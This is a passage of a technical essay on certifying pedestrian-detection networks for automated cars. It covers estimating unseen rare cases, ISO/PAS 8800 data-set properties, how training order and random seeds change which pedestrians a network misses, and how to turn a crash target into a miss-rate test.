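If 120 types each occurred exactly once among a million encounters, the chance that the next encounter is of a new type is about 0.00012, or one in 8,333. At five encounters a mile, the car would meet a new type about every 1,700 miles. A fleet driving 10,000 miles a day would meet about six a day at first. Many of these encounters might be harmless. If the network failed on one new type in ten, it would fail this way about every 17,000 miles.

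The estimate assumes that encounters are independent and that future driving resembles the sample. A fleet that passes the same strange roadworks every morning breaks the first assumption. It records the roadworks many times instead of once, which makes the estimate too low. Counting frames instead of encounters has the same effect on a much larger scale. Driving in a new city or season breaks the second assumption. The count is also incomplete if the company includes only what its perception system detects, because it leaves out objects that the system always misses.

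The answer also depends on how finely the company divides encounters into types. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) extended the estimate to types with fewer than a chosen number of examples and applied it to data from wearable motion sensors. Dividing the same 1,533 recordings into 14, 44 and then 78 types raised the share of poorly covered activity. With still finer types, about 95 percent of the probability fell on types with fewer than five examples. That figure is partly a result of dividing a small sample into so many types. Successive recordings also overlapped by half, so they were not independent. The paper reported a similar figure for hospital records but did not test the method on driving. An assessor should fix the types before seeing the counts, because a company could otherwise improve its estimate by merging types.

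### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of data sets

Under ISO/PAS 8800, the international specification on AI safety in road vehicles, companies should treat a data set as a safety-related product. They should write requirements for it, design and build it, check it against those requirements, confirm that it suits its purpose and maintain it as conditions change. They should also analyse how defects in the data could cause dangerous behaviour.

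Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, a review by engineers at the chipmaker Qualcomm, list nine properties from the specification. They checked whether the published documentation of well-known data sets gave explicit evidence, partial evidence or none for each property:

| Property | What an assessor looks for | KITTI | nuScenes | Waymo Open Dataset |
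|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Label checks and measured error rates | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Completeness | Targets for covering the operating conditions | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Correctness | Data that match the real scene | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Independence | No leakage between training and test data | Partial | None | None |
| Integrity | Protection against corrupted data | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
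| Representativeness | Proportions that match the intended use | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Temporality | Plans for data that go out of date | None | Partial | Partial |
| Traceability | Records of how people used the data | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |
| Verifiability | Objective checks that others can repeat | Explicit | Explicit | Explicit |

Because Abbaspour and colleagues reviewed documents rather than images, "partial" means only that a data set's makers have not shown it to be representative. The review also covered research data sets, and companies' private ones may be better or worse. Still, the makers of the research data sets documented what other researchers need to repeat an experiment much more fully than what a certifier needs to judge coverage.

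Measured performance can depend on whether the test data are independent of the training data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe a study of nuScenes and another public data set, Argoverse 2, in which the training and test recordings often came from the same places. When researchers separated the recordings geographically, the measured performance of networks that draw road maps dropped significantly. Cityscapes avoids this problem by keeping all the recordings from each city in either the training, validation or test set.

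The review also shows that a requirement can easily fail to ensure coverage. One example requires at least 10,000 fully labelled images, so a set of 11,000 with only 9,500 labelled fails. If that were the only requirement, 12,500 labelled images of a single car park would pass.

### Concentrating on risky conditions

Nobody can closely inspect every frame in a large data set. In *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC*, Hüger (2026), who works at Volkswagen's software company Cariad, proposes concentrating on "risk slices", groups of frames that show a dangerous condition. Hüger asked a language model to suggest hazards for pedestrian detection, then cut the list by hand to six: night, people close to vehicles, small or distant people, blur, glare and crowds. Each slice has a weight based on how severe a miss would be, how common the condition is, how hard detection is and how likely people are to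 trust the system too much. A frame's score is the sum of the weights of the slices it belongs to.

Hüger scored 1,000 frames from a public data set and selected the top 200. A small, general-purpose detector missed at least one pedestrian in a risky condition in 98.5 percent of those frames, compared with 34.0 percent of 200 random frames and 35.0 percent of frames selected by a simple rule.

Most of that improvement follows from how Hüger defined a success. Of the 1,000 frames, 634 belonged to no slice, and a missed pedestrian in one of those did not count as a success. A random sample of 200 would contain about 73 frames that could count, and 68 did. The detector therefore failed in nearly every eligible frame, however Hüger chose them. It was a poor detector for this task, missing 95.5 percent of the pedestrians in the random sample. Three of the slices relied on the same detector to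 find people, so a frame where it found nobody could not enter those slices.

Hüger's reporting rule is more useful to a certifier. It requires every result to come with a statement of how well the data cover each slice. An overall score would not have shown that only two of the 1,000 frames counted as night and three as glare. With so few, the experiment provides almost no evidence about either condition, however carefully anyone selects the frames.

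### Filling the gaps

A company that knows which cases its training data lack can use its fleet to look for them. Software flags likely errors in recordings, people correct the labels, and engineers retrain the network. Abbaspour and colleagues report that Tesla had gathered more than 9 billion miles of supervised driving data by early 2026. At five encounters a mile, an event that occurs once in 10 million encounters would turn up about 4,500 times in that distance.

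Finding those 4,500 cases is harder. Liu and Feng describe Tesla's approach of comparing what human drivers do with what the software would have done, but note that the literature gives no details. Such a comparison can miss a hazard that neither the driver nor the software noticed. Fleet recordings have the great advantage of being real. *From Big Data to Fast Data* (2026) points out that they include sensor noise and other flaws along with rare events.

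Synthetic images can show situations that are too rare or dangerous to record. In *SynthDrive* (2025), adding computer-generated rare objects to the training data raised detection scores for such objects by 2 to 4 percent. But some reported gains come from extra training. Researchers often train a network first on synthetic images and then on real ones, which gives it twice as many training passes as the network trained only on real images. When both networks received equal training in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks* (2025), the benefit became negligible. A new method that edits driving videos still improved detection with equal training, though synthetic samples made up less than 2 percent of the data.

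Abrecht and colleagues warn that synthetic images may differ from what the car's own cameras record, so a developer has to confirm any improvement on real images. Synthetic images are best for gaps engineers have already identified, because a simulator won't produce a type of road user that nobody thought to model. They therefore do little to reduce the number of surprises that the Good–Turing method estimates.

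Developers can also choose new training data based on where the network fails. *Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving* (Bernhard, 2024) used earlier test results to choose new simulated pedestrian scenes that were likely to make a detector fail. Training on images from the failures then made the detector more robust in difficult scenes. With real recordings, developers can select frames where the network is uncertain or two networks disagree, although this will miss objects that both networks confidently overlook. Abrecht and colleagues point out that adding many rare cases can worsen performance on common ones.

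Selecting examples in any of these ways makes the training data more useful but less like ordinary driving. Both the $3/n$ formula and the Good–Turing estimate need a random sample of encounters, so a company should set one aside before the selection begins.

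## Measuring how much data order and chance change the trained network

Even if their training data had no known gaps, two engineering teams could train the same network design on the same data and get networks that miss different pedestrians, simply because they shuffled the examples differently. A certifier needs to know how large these differences are, and whether they change the overall failure rate or only which cases fail.

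### Why order changes the weights

The order of training data can change the result even for a network with a single weight, $w$, and two training images. On a daytime image the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, which is lowest at $w=1$. On a night image it is $\frac{3}{2}(w+1)^2$, which is lowest at $w=-1$ and curves three times as sharply. Training starts at $w=0$ with a step size of 0.1. If the day image comes first, the weight moves to 0.1 and then to −0.23. If the night image comes first, it moves to −0.3 and then to −0.17. The final weights differ because the second step starts where the first one ended, and the second image's loss has a different slope there than at $w=0$.

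For two batches, A and B, the gap between the two orders is approximately

$$w_{AB} - w_{BA} \approx \eta^2\left(H_B \nabla \ell_A - H_A \nabla \ell_B\right)$$

where $H$ is the curvature of a batch's loss, meaning how fast its slope changes as the weights move. In the example this gives $0.01 \times (3 \times (-1) - 1 \times 3) = -0.06$, exactly the gap between −0.23 and −0.17.

With one weight, the gap closes if the steps gradually shrink, as they usually do in training. Both orders then lead to −0.5, the single lowest point of the two losses together. A neural network's loss has many low points, so a small early difference can send two runs towards different ones. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) repeatedly trained a linear model, which has only one low point, and its accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 0.01 percentage points between runs. The accuracy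 of neural networks trained on the same images varied many times more.

Shuffling makes most order effects cancel out over a long training run, but a fixed order can let them build up. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on arithmetic with remainders, using the same examples in different orders. Two fixed orders led to 99.5 percent accuracy on new problems. Reshuffling before every pass led to 0.3 percent after 5,000 passes, and another fixed order prevented learning altogether. Street scenes lack the numerical structure of this task, so we shouldn't expect effects that large in a pedestrian detector. But an auditor could not detect such an effect even by inspecting every training example, so companies have good reason to record the order as well as the data.

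### Training in stages

Companies often train a network in stages, perhaps on general photographs first, then on driving scenes, then on a small set of images of a new type of road user. The order of these stages can matter far more than the order of the images within each stage.

If the single-weight network trains only on the day image until it stops improving, its weight reaches 1 and its daytime loss falls to zero. If it then trains only on the night image, the weight moves to −1 and the daytime loss rises to 2. Training on both together would have left the daytime loss at 1.125. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Later training erases an earlier skill because the later loss includes no penalty for losing it. This can happen even in a network large enough to hold both skills. Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing older examples into each new stage. A certifier should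 still ask for results in every operating condition after the last stage, because earlier results were measured before the weights changed.

A final stage with few examples also leaves more to chance. Jordan took a large language model that had already learned from general text and trained it 1,000 times on 3,668 labelled examples. Its accuracy had an estimated standard deviation of 2.08 points between runs, compared with 0.21 for a smaller version of the model. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted a general model to detect unusual objects using little data, and found that the standard deviation across three seeds averaged 28 percent of the mean score. A detector trained on millions of driving scenes should vary much less between runs, but a company that teaches it a new type of road user from a few hundred pictures may have the same problem.

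### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, isolated the effect of shuffling by training 100 networks from identical starting weights and changing only the order of the examples. The networks sorted small photographs into ten classes, such as cats and trucks. They were about 90 percent accurate, with a standard deviation of only 0.25 percentage points. But pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 10.6 percent of the test images, a share engineers call churn.

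Other sources of chance had nearly the same effect. Changing only the starting weights produced churn of 10.7 percent, and so did changing everything at once. Rounding differences in the graphics processors (GPUs) used for training alone produced 10.5 percent. Summers and Dinneen then changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one run, this changed accuracy by more than 10 percentage points after three passes through the data, though both networks were about 90 percent accurate by the end of training. When they repeated the experiment with different weights, the trained networks varied roughly as much as they did with any other source of chance.

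Data order is therefore one of many small disturbances that training amplifies, and fixing it alone helps little. Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues found in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) that churn was about 8 percent whether or not they fixed the order, while fixing only the starting weights reduced it to 5.7 percent. Jordan's results were closer to those of Summers and Dinneen, but only in long training runs. In short runs, each source of chance accounted for part of the variation.

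Churn of 10.6 percent is less alarming given that each network was wrong on about 10 percent of the images. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) states that two classifiers with accuracies of 90 and 91 percent may differ on as few as 1 percent of cases or as many as 19 percent. If two networks are equally accurate, each gets right the same number of images that the other gets wrong. With churn of 10.6 percent, that number can be at most 5.3 percent of the images. This would still be a lot of negative flips if a company replaced one network with the other, even though the average score would not change.

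### How much of the variation is luck

Jordan trained 60,000 networks on the same set of photographs from ten classes to test whether the best-scoring network is really better. Their average accuracy was 94.42 percent, and the best and worst were 1.4 percentage points apart. Jordan then split the test images in half. The quarter of networks that scored best on the first half were only 0.02 points more accurate than average on the second.

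The high-scoring networks were mostly lucky, because the networks' errors on different images were almost independent. For example, 36.2 percent of the networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7 percent classified another correctly. If the errors were fully independent, 21.97 percent would get both right, and 21.83 percent did. A test score therefore varies from run to run even if every network is equally good, just as the number of heads varies when you toss thousands of coins, each with its own bias.

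Jordan used this to separate luck from real differences in quality. Let $\varepsilon_i$ be the share of networks that get image $i$ wrong, and let $n$ be the number of test images. Independent errors would give the test score a variance of $\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$. Jordan subtracted this from the variance actually observed:

$$\hat{\sigma}^2 = \frac{n}{n-1}\left(\text{Var}(\text{test error}) - \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)\right)$$

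The remainder estimates how much the error rate would vary between networks on an unlimited supply of similar images. For the ten-class photographs, the observed standard deviation was 0.149 points, and luck accounted for 0.145. Subtracting the variances (the squares of these figures) gives an estimated true standard deviation of 0.033 points. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, the estimate was 0.034 points.

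When there are only two possible answers, a simpler formula predicts the luck in advance:

$$\text{Var}(\text{test error}) \approx \frac{\text{error}}{2n}$$

This estimate assumes that the networks are calibrated as a group. For example, of the images that 30 percent of the networks label "pedestrian", 30 percent really show one. On images that a share $q$ of the networks label "pedestrian", a randomly chosen network is then wrong with probability $2q(1-q)$. The variance of its error on each image is half that, $q(1-q)$, and averaging over $n$ images divides the variance by $n$. If networks make errors on 4 percent of 10,000 images, the standard deviation of the error rate between training runs is $\sqrt{0.04/20{,}000} = 0.0014$, or 0.14 percentage points, so two runs with error rates of 3.9 and 4.1 percent could easily be equally good.

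In familiar conditions, the average error rate carries over well from one network to the next, which weakens the argument that evidence about one is no guide to another. But networks with similar error rates may still fail to see different people. A standard deviation of 0.033 percentage points is small compared with error rates of several percent, but it amounts to about 3 failures in 10,000 cases, which could exceed the total failure rate a safety target allows.

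Jordan's analysis also helps explain a more recent result that seems to conflict with the one-bit experiment. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained image-generating networks and scored each one by how closely its images' statistics matched those of real photographs. Scores averaged about 35. Changing only the data order gave a standard deviation of 0.221, and changing all the random choices gave 0.438. Repeating training with the same seed, so that only the hardware's rounding differed, gave 0.047. The rounding still moved the weights by 5 to 6 percent, so it produced different networks of nearly equal quality.

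Summers and Dinneen found about the same spread in accuracy from rounding as from shuffling. Most of that spread was probably due to chance in a finite test set, and would be similar whatever disturbed the training. The one-bit result therefore shows that tiny changes lead to different mistakes, but is weaker evidence that they make networks better or worse. Dufour and colleagues used a score for a whole set of images, which cannot show how much the results on individual images changed. They also found that changing the data order usually made little difference but occasionally produced a much worse run, which a company training only three networks would probably miss.

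### When equal test scores hide different behaviour

Jordan found much larger real differences when the test images did not resemble the training images. On ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same kinds of objects, the true standard deviation between runs was 0.257 points, more than seven times as large as on ordinary photographs. A typical group of 50 networks would include two that differed by more than one point.

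D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, attribute such differences to underspecification. Training data often allow several ways to solve a task, so the same training procedure can produce networks that score equally well on ordinary tests but behave differently in other conditions. In Koopman's example of the orange safety shirts, chance may decide whether the company gets a network that looks for orange or for arms and legs.

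A much simpler task shows how this happens. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small networks to judge strings of brackets. In the training examples, checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets gave the same answers as checking that they were properly nested. All the networks reached at least 99 percent accuracy on similar strings. When given strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order, some networks followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. The networks differed in size and training settings as well as random seed, so chance was only part of the reason.

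Data order alone can change how well a trained network handles unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained networks from fixed, pretrained weights to tell whether two shapes were the same. The only random element was how the examples were divided into batches. In each of the two best setups, most of the five runs coped with unfamiliar kinds of shape, but one or two did substantially worse on all three unfamiliar test sets.

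D'Amour and colleagues measured the problem by training 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, changing only the random seed. They tested the networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures, strongly distorted copies of those pictures, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation between runs (points) |
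|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 | 0.3 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 | 0.2 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 | 2.4 |

A network's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on distorted ones. The pixelation result is a poor guide to how much data order and chance would matter on the road, because the distortions were the most severe in the benchmark and no company would deploy a detector that was right a fifth of the time. The table does show that the effect depends heavily on the type of distortion. Testing only with altered brightness would have made the training procedure look almost perfectly consistent.

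The average score also didn't show much of the disagreement between networks. Pairs of networks with nearly equal ObjectNet scores disagreed on 51 percent of ObjectNet pictures, compared with 16 percent of ImageNet pictures. Part of that increase came from the choice of objects, since the pairs disagreed on 24.5 percent of ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. For a larger network first trained on another huge image collection, the comparable figures were 9.4 and 25.3 percent.

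The networks could also agree on a wrong answer. Two ResNet-50s gave the same answer on about 49 percent of ObjectNet pictures, but each was correct on only about 26 percent, so they must have made the same mistake on at least about 23 percent.

D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect eye disease in retinal photographs, varying only the random starting weights of the final stage. The networks' performance varied more on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on photographs from camera types included in it. A carmaker that changes its camera supplier could face the same problem.

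Variation is not always much larger in unfamiliar conditions. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests built around realistic changes in data, found average standard deviations of 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on familiar data, excluding two data sets where small subgroups inflated the variation. The paper suggests the difference may be small because the collection includes training data from several sources and a shifted validation set for choosing between networks. Carmakers can also train on data from several sources and use a shifted validation set.

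### Evidence from detectors and driving models

Most of these experiments used image classifiers, which give each picture one label. A driving system has to locate many objects at once, and there is much less evidence about how retraining changes its detections.

Several recent papers report small changes in average detection scores, all on scales of 0 to 100. In *Order Matters* (2026), the standard deviation across three seeds was 0.06 to 0.15 points for four detectors of everyday objects. *Foundation Model Priors Enhance Object Focus in Feature Space* (2025) reports 0.29 for a detector adapted from clear to foggy streets, and *LUMA* (2026) reports 0.11 for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. A street-scene detector in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) varied more, with a standard deviation of 0.82 across five seeds.

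Long-range 3D detection appears less stable. In *EviScope* (2026), scores from seven runs of an existing detector spanned 1.5 points, and scores from seven runs of a modified version spanned 3.7. The two best published results on the same benchmark were only 1.0 point apart, and each came from a single run. The researchers estimated that they would need about 80 pairs of runs, or roughly 1,200 days of GPU time, to tell reliably whether their modification helped.

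Results for networks that drive vary even more widely. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) trained one model twelve times and found that its success rate in dense simulated traffic could change by up to 42 percent. Starting from pretrained weights cut the variation from 23 to 4 percent on empty roads, but only from 42 to 38 percent in dense traffic. Newer systems can be far more consistent. The final score of a planner in *CLOVER* (2026) differed by less than 0.02 points across three seeds. The benchmark results in *Auto-JEPA* (2026) don't measure this variation because they come from one trained network, partly because the full evaluation is expensive. *MOVER* (2026) used three seeds for its simulated drives but only one for its tests on recorded data.

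All these figures are averages, which could stay the same even if the detectors missed different people. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) comes closer to what a certifier needs. It found that versions of a detector with similar overall accuracy disagreed about the boxes around people in 30 to 50 percent of everyday photographs. But it created these versions by randomly switching off parts of one trained network, because retraining would have taken too long. Retrained driving detectors might disagree much more or much less.

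### Measuring the spread before certification

A carmaker can measure these effects on its own detector by retraining it with different seeds and comparing the networks on the same recorded encounters. The encounters should include a random sample of ordinary driving and separate samples of difficult or unfamiliar conditions, such as heavy rain, low sun, a new city or a replacement camera. For each condition, the company should report the average miss rate, the spread between networks, the worst result and the churn. It should also list the encounters that every network missed, because these misses probably come from a gap in the data rather than from chance in training.

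Suppose ten networks sort 10,000 road scenes into those with and without a pedestrian. In dry daylight, their average error rate is 4 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points. Luck alone would produce about 0.14, so the networks are almost equally good. On rainy nights, the average is 10 percent and the standard deviation is 1.0 point, while luck alone would produce 0.2. The true standard deviation is therefore $\sqrt{1.0^2 - 0.2^2} = 0.98$ points. If the acceptance criterion for this task is an error rate of at most 12 percent, the average network passes. But about one training run in fifty would fail, assuming the results follow a bell curve.

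For the rainy scenes, the company should calculate the variation due to chance from the individual results, using Jordan's first formula. The shortcut, $\text{error}/(2n)$, assumes the networks are calibrated, which may not be true in unfamiliar conditions. With only ten networks, the estimated spread is uncertain by about a quarter.

Ten runs are also too few to reliably reveal rare bad ones. If one run in 20 goes badly, there is a 60 percent chance that all ten look fine. By the $3/n$ formula, a company would need about 60 runs, all good, to be 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 20 goes badly. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, also argue that the usual three to ten runs are too few. They trained networks 100 times in each of 186 settings. Image classifiers had mostly regular distributions of scores, but forecasting models had nearly three times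 as many unusually bad runs. A good average score did not reliably indicate a small spread, and larger image classifiers were not consistently steadier than smaller ones. The study did not include detectors, so carmakers cannot assume that theirs follow the more regular pattern.

Simulated driving tests also add randomness. In *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation* (2022), driving scores changed both when researchers repeated the training and when they repeated the validation with a new seed. Running one unchanged network through the simulator several times shows how much of the spread in scores comes from the test.

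The frozen network that goes into the car still needs its own test results. In this example, the results for dry daylight would apply fairly well to a retrained version, but the company would have to repeat all the rainy-night tests.

### Repeating a training run exactly

An obvious remedy for the effects of order and chance is to record every random choice and make training repeatable. Bhojanapalli and colleagues got identical networks and zero churn on CPUs by fixing the starting weights, the data order and the random changes to images. The same method still left churn of 3.7 percent on GPUs, which may add the same numbers in a different order each time. Summers and Dinneen could switch off this GPU behaviour in their software, but doing so reduced speed by about 15 percent.

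Repeatable training lets an auditor do an exact check of where the weights came from, and lets engineers change one setting knowing that nothing else differed. But repeating a run also reproduces its blind spots, and adding even one image to the data changes the calculation. The one-bit experiment suggests that the new network's mistakes could then differ from the original's as much as if the company had changed the seed.

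Hardware can also affect a network after training. In *Detectable by Design* (2026), two runs of the same three-dimensional model with the same seed gave outputs that differed by less than 0.0003. This difference occasionally changed which of several neighbouring points the software kept, but affected only 0.1 percent of the selected points on average. Tests should therefore run on the same type of computer that the car uses.

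### Averaging several networks

A company can leave chance in training and average the outputs of several trained networks, so that their individual mistakes partly cancel. Averaging two networks that differed only in data order raised accuracy by 1.8 points in Summers and Dinneen's experiment. In *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, combining five detectors raised the score from an average of 51.5 to 54.3.

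The gains from averaging more networks shrink quickly. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found in *Pre-training under infinite compute* that the part of a language model's loss that averaging can remove falls roughly in proportion to one over the number of networks. Adding a second network removes half of that part, but adding a fifth network removes only another 5 percent of the original amount. Averaging does not remove mistakes that all the networks share. If the training data contain no wheelchair users at night, five networks may all miss one, and then their average will too.

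Running five networks also takes about five times as much computing, which is a serious problem in a car that must react within a fraction of a second. Developers can instead train one network to imitate their average output, a method called distillation. Kim and colleagues distilled eight language models into one and kept 83 percent of the improvement. Bhojanapalli and colleagues caution that a distilled network may not have lower churn. Distillation is also a training run with its own seed, so the company has to test the distilled network rather than rely on the original group's results.

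## Testing and verifying the finished network

A certifier who receives a frozen network needs a number to test it against. The latest safety standards call for quantitative acceptance criteria, but *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Perception Functions* (Burton, Hellert and colleagues, 2022) describes deriving one for a learned function as a challenge in itself. Society's limits are set in crashes, so they can't be applied directly to a detector that outputs bounding boxes. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this gap with two sample claims from an earlier template for safety arguments. One limits a vehicle to 89 crashes per million miles, and the other states that a detector correctly identifies traffic lights in 87 percent of the images that contain them. The template does not explain how the detector's accuracy affects the crash rate.

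### From a crash target to a miss rate

Salay and colleagues treat the tolerable probability of a crash caused by misperception as a budget, which they divide among dangerous situations. Each situation combines a driving scenario with the perception errors that would make it dangerous. In one example, the car is waiting to turn left as another vehicle approaches. If the perception system misses the oncoming vehicle for long enough, or misjudges its speed, the car turns into its path. The probability of such a crash is a product of three terms:

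$$P(\text{crash}) = P(\text{scenario}) \times P(\text{errors} \mid \text{scenario}) \times P(\text{crash} \mid \text{errors, scenario})$$

The network mainly affects the middle term. The first term depends on where and when the car drives, and the third depends on speeds, brakes and other road users.

Here is an example with assumed figures. A company tolerates one serious crash caused by a missed pedestrian per 100 million miles. At five pedestrian encounters a mile, that distance contains 500 million encounters. Most missed pedestrians stay on the pavement or are never in the car's way, so suppose that one miss in a thousand leads to a serious crash. The company can then tolerate 1,000 misses in 500 million encounters, or two per million:

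$$p_{\max} = \frac{10^{-8} \text{ crashes per mile}}{5 \text{ encounters per mile} \times 10^{-3} \text{ crashes per miss}} = 2 \times 10^{-6}$$

The weakest figure here is the assumption that one miss in a thousand leads to a crash. If one in a hundred does instead, the network can miss at most one pedestrian in five million. Salay and colleagues suggest estimating this rate by inserting misses into simulated drives and counting the crashes. A company can also assume that every miss causes a crash, which is safe but makes the requirement a thousand times stricter.

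Part of the budget has to be reserved for situations that nobody listed. Salay and colleagues point to a US government list of pre-crash scenarios that covers 99.4 percent of reported crashes involving light vehicles, and suggest basing the reserve on the remaining 0.6 percent. They acknowledge that this assumes automated cars crash in the same situations as human drivers. Many of an automated car's crashes might happen in situations where people rarely crash, so the reserve should probably be larger.

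The limit of two misses per million is also an average over all conditions. If 10 percent of encounters happen on rainy nights, and the network misses 11 per million of those and 1 per million of the rest, it meets the limit exactly. A certifier who finds the rainy-night miss rate unacceptable for pedestrians needs a separate limit for rainy nights.

Finally, the requirement has to state when a detection comes too late. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, use the car's stopping distance in metres:

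$$d = \frac{s\,r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250\,f}$$

Here $s$ is the speed in kilometres per hour, $r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the friction between tyres and road. At 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction time, the stopping distance is 25.84 metres on dry asphalt and 50.72 metres on wet asphalt. At 45 miles per hour, the distances are 48 and 104 metres. At that speed, a car that detects a pedestrian 60 metres ahead can stop in time on a dry road but not on a wet one. Vassilev and colleagues tested five detectors on stop signs, mostly in simulation, and found that poor light, such as in fog or when the sun is low, worsened detection the most. Detection also worsened with distance, so it is harder at the longer range that a wet road requires.

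### How many encounters without a miss

The $3/n$ formula turns this limit into a length of test. It rules out every miss rate $p$ that would give the network less than a 5 percent chance of getting through $n$ independent encounters without a miss. At the boundary,

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.0$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. A limit of two per million requires $n = 3/(2 \times 10^{-6})$, or 1.5 million independent encounters without a miss. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6 and the test requires 2.3 million encounters.

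At five encounters a mile, 1.5 million encounters take 300,000 miles of driving, while demonstrating the crash rate directly takes 300 million miles without a crash. This thousandfold reduction comes entirely from assuming that one miss in a thousand leads to a crash.

A network that meets the limit can easily fail this test. If it misses one pedestrian per million, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 1.5 million encounters without a miss. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, it would need a miss rate of about one in 14 million. A company can choose a longer test that permits one miss and takes about 2.4 million encounters, but it has to choose before testing starts. If it begins with the shorter test and extends it only after a miss, a network that exceeds the limit gets two chances to pass.

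Salay and colleagues calculate the upper limit differently. They take the measured error rate $m$ in a sample of $N$ frames and add a margin for sampling error, which for 99 percent confidence is

$$2.58\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{N}}$$

They apply this approximation to samples of more than 30. It works well when a test records dozens of errors, but if there are none, $m$ and the margin are both zero, so the formula would give an upper limit of zero after 31 perfect frames. For rare misses, a certifier should use the zero-failure bound instead.

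Both calculations also depend on knowing which pedestrians were there. Hoss and colleagues list this reference data as one of the main parts of a perception test, along with the test criteria and the scenarios. If the reference data leaves out 1 percent of the pedestrians in 1.5 million encounters, the test cannot detect a miss in any of those 15,000 cases. These pedestrians are probably harder to detect than average, especially if software similar to the car's own helped to produce the labels.

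### Why frames are not separate trials

At 100 frames per encounter, 1.5 million frames contain only 15,000 encounters. If the network misses none of them, the $3/n$ formula gives a limit of one miss in 5,000 encounters, a hundred times weaker than the company needs.

The frames are not independent because whatever makes a pedestrian hard to detect usually lasts. If her dark coat blends into a wall in one frame, it will almost certainly do so a tenth of a second later. Statisticians often approximate the number of independent observations in such data as

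$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

where $N$ is the number of frames, $k$ the number of frames per encounter and $\rho$ the correlation between results within an encounter. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 1.5 million frames to about 138,000 independent observations. Counting each encounter once avoids having to estimate the correlation.

The same mistake can make a detector look far safer than it is. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10 percent of frames, and a crash happens only if it misses ten frames in a row. If the misses were independent, the chance of ten in a row would be $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion. If every miss had a cause that lasted for the whole encounter, the chance would be 10 percent. Salay and colleagues note that in the left-turn scenario, rain can disturb each measurement separately, whereas an oncoming car with an awkwardly reflective surface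 causes the same error repeatedly. They therefore use a different formula for each condition to calculate the chance of a dangerous sequence from frame errors.

Encounters can also depend on one another. A thousand pedestrians on one avenue under the same low sun provide much less evidence than a thousand from different streets and days. A company should spread its sample widely and treat encounters from the same drive as a group when it calculates confidence.

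### What average scores hide

Developers usually report recall, the share of labelled objects that the detector finds, or mean average precision, which also penalises false detections and averages the results over object classes. Both require a rule for deciding whether a detected box matches an object. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual rule, which divides the area that the detected and true boxes share by the total area they cover. Some benchmarks accept a ratio of 0.5 and others require 0.7. The calculation does not include the object's speed or whether the car is about to hit it.

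Two detectors tested on the same 10,000 pedestrians can both have a recall of 95 percent but miss different pedestrians. If 100 of the pedestrians are in the car's path and close to its stopping distance, one detector could miss 500 distant pedestrians and none of the 100, while the other misses 450 distant pedestrians and 50 of the 100.

Scores calculated over frames hide the difference between brief and lasting misses in the same way. A detector that misses every pedestrian in one frame out of 20 has the same recall as one that misses one pedestrian out of 20 in every frame. Tracking software can bridge the first detector's gaps, but it can't track a person the second detector never finds.

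Volk and colleagues weight misses by the harm they could cause. Their method predicts where the car and every other road user will be over the time the car needs to brake, plus 10 percent. If an undetected road user would come closer than a safe distance, it estimates the impact speed and the likely injuries. It then multiplies the frame's score by 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect, 0.75 if it might cause minor injuries, 0.5 for serious ones and 0 if someone would probably die. Correct detections elsewhere in the frame therefore can't offset a potentially fatal miss.

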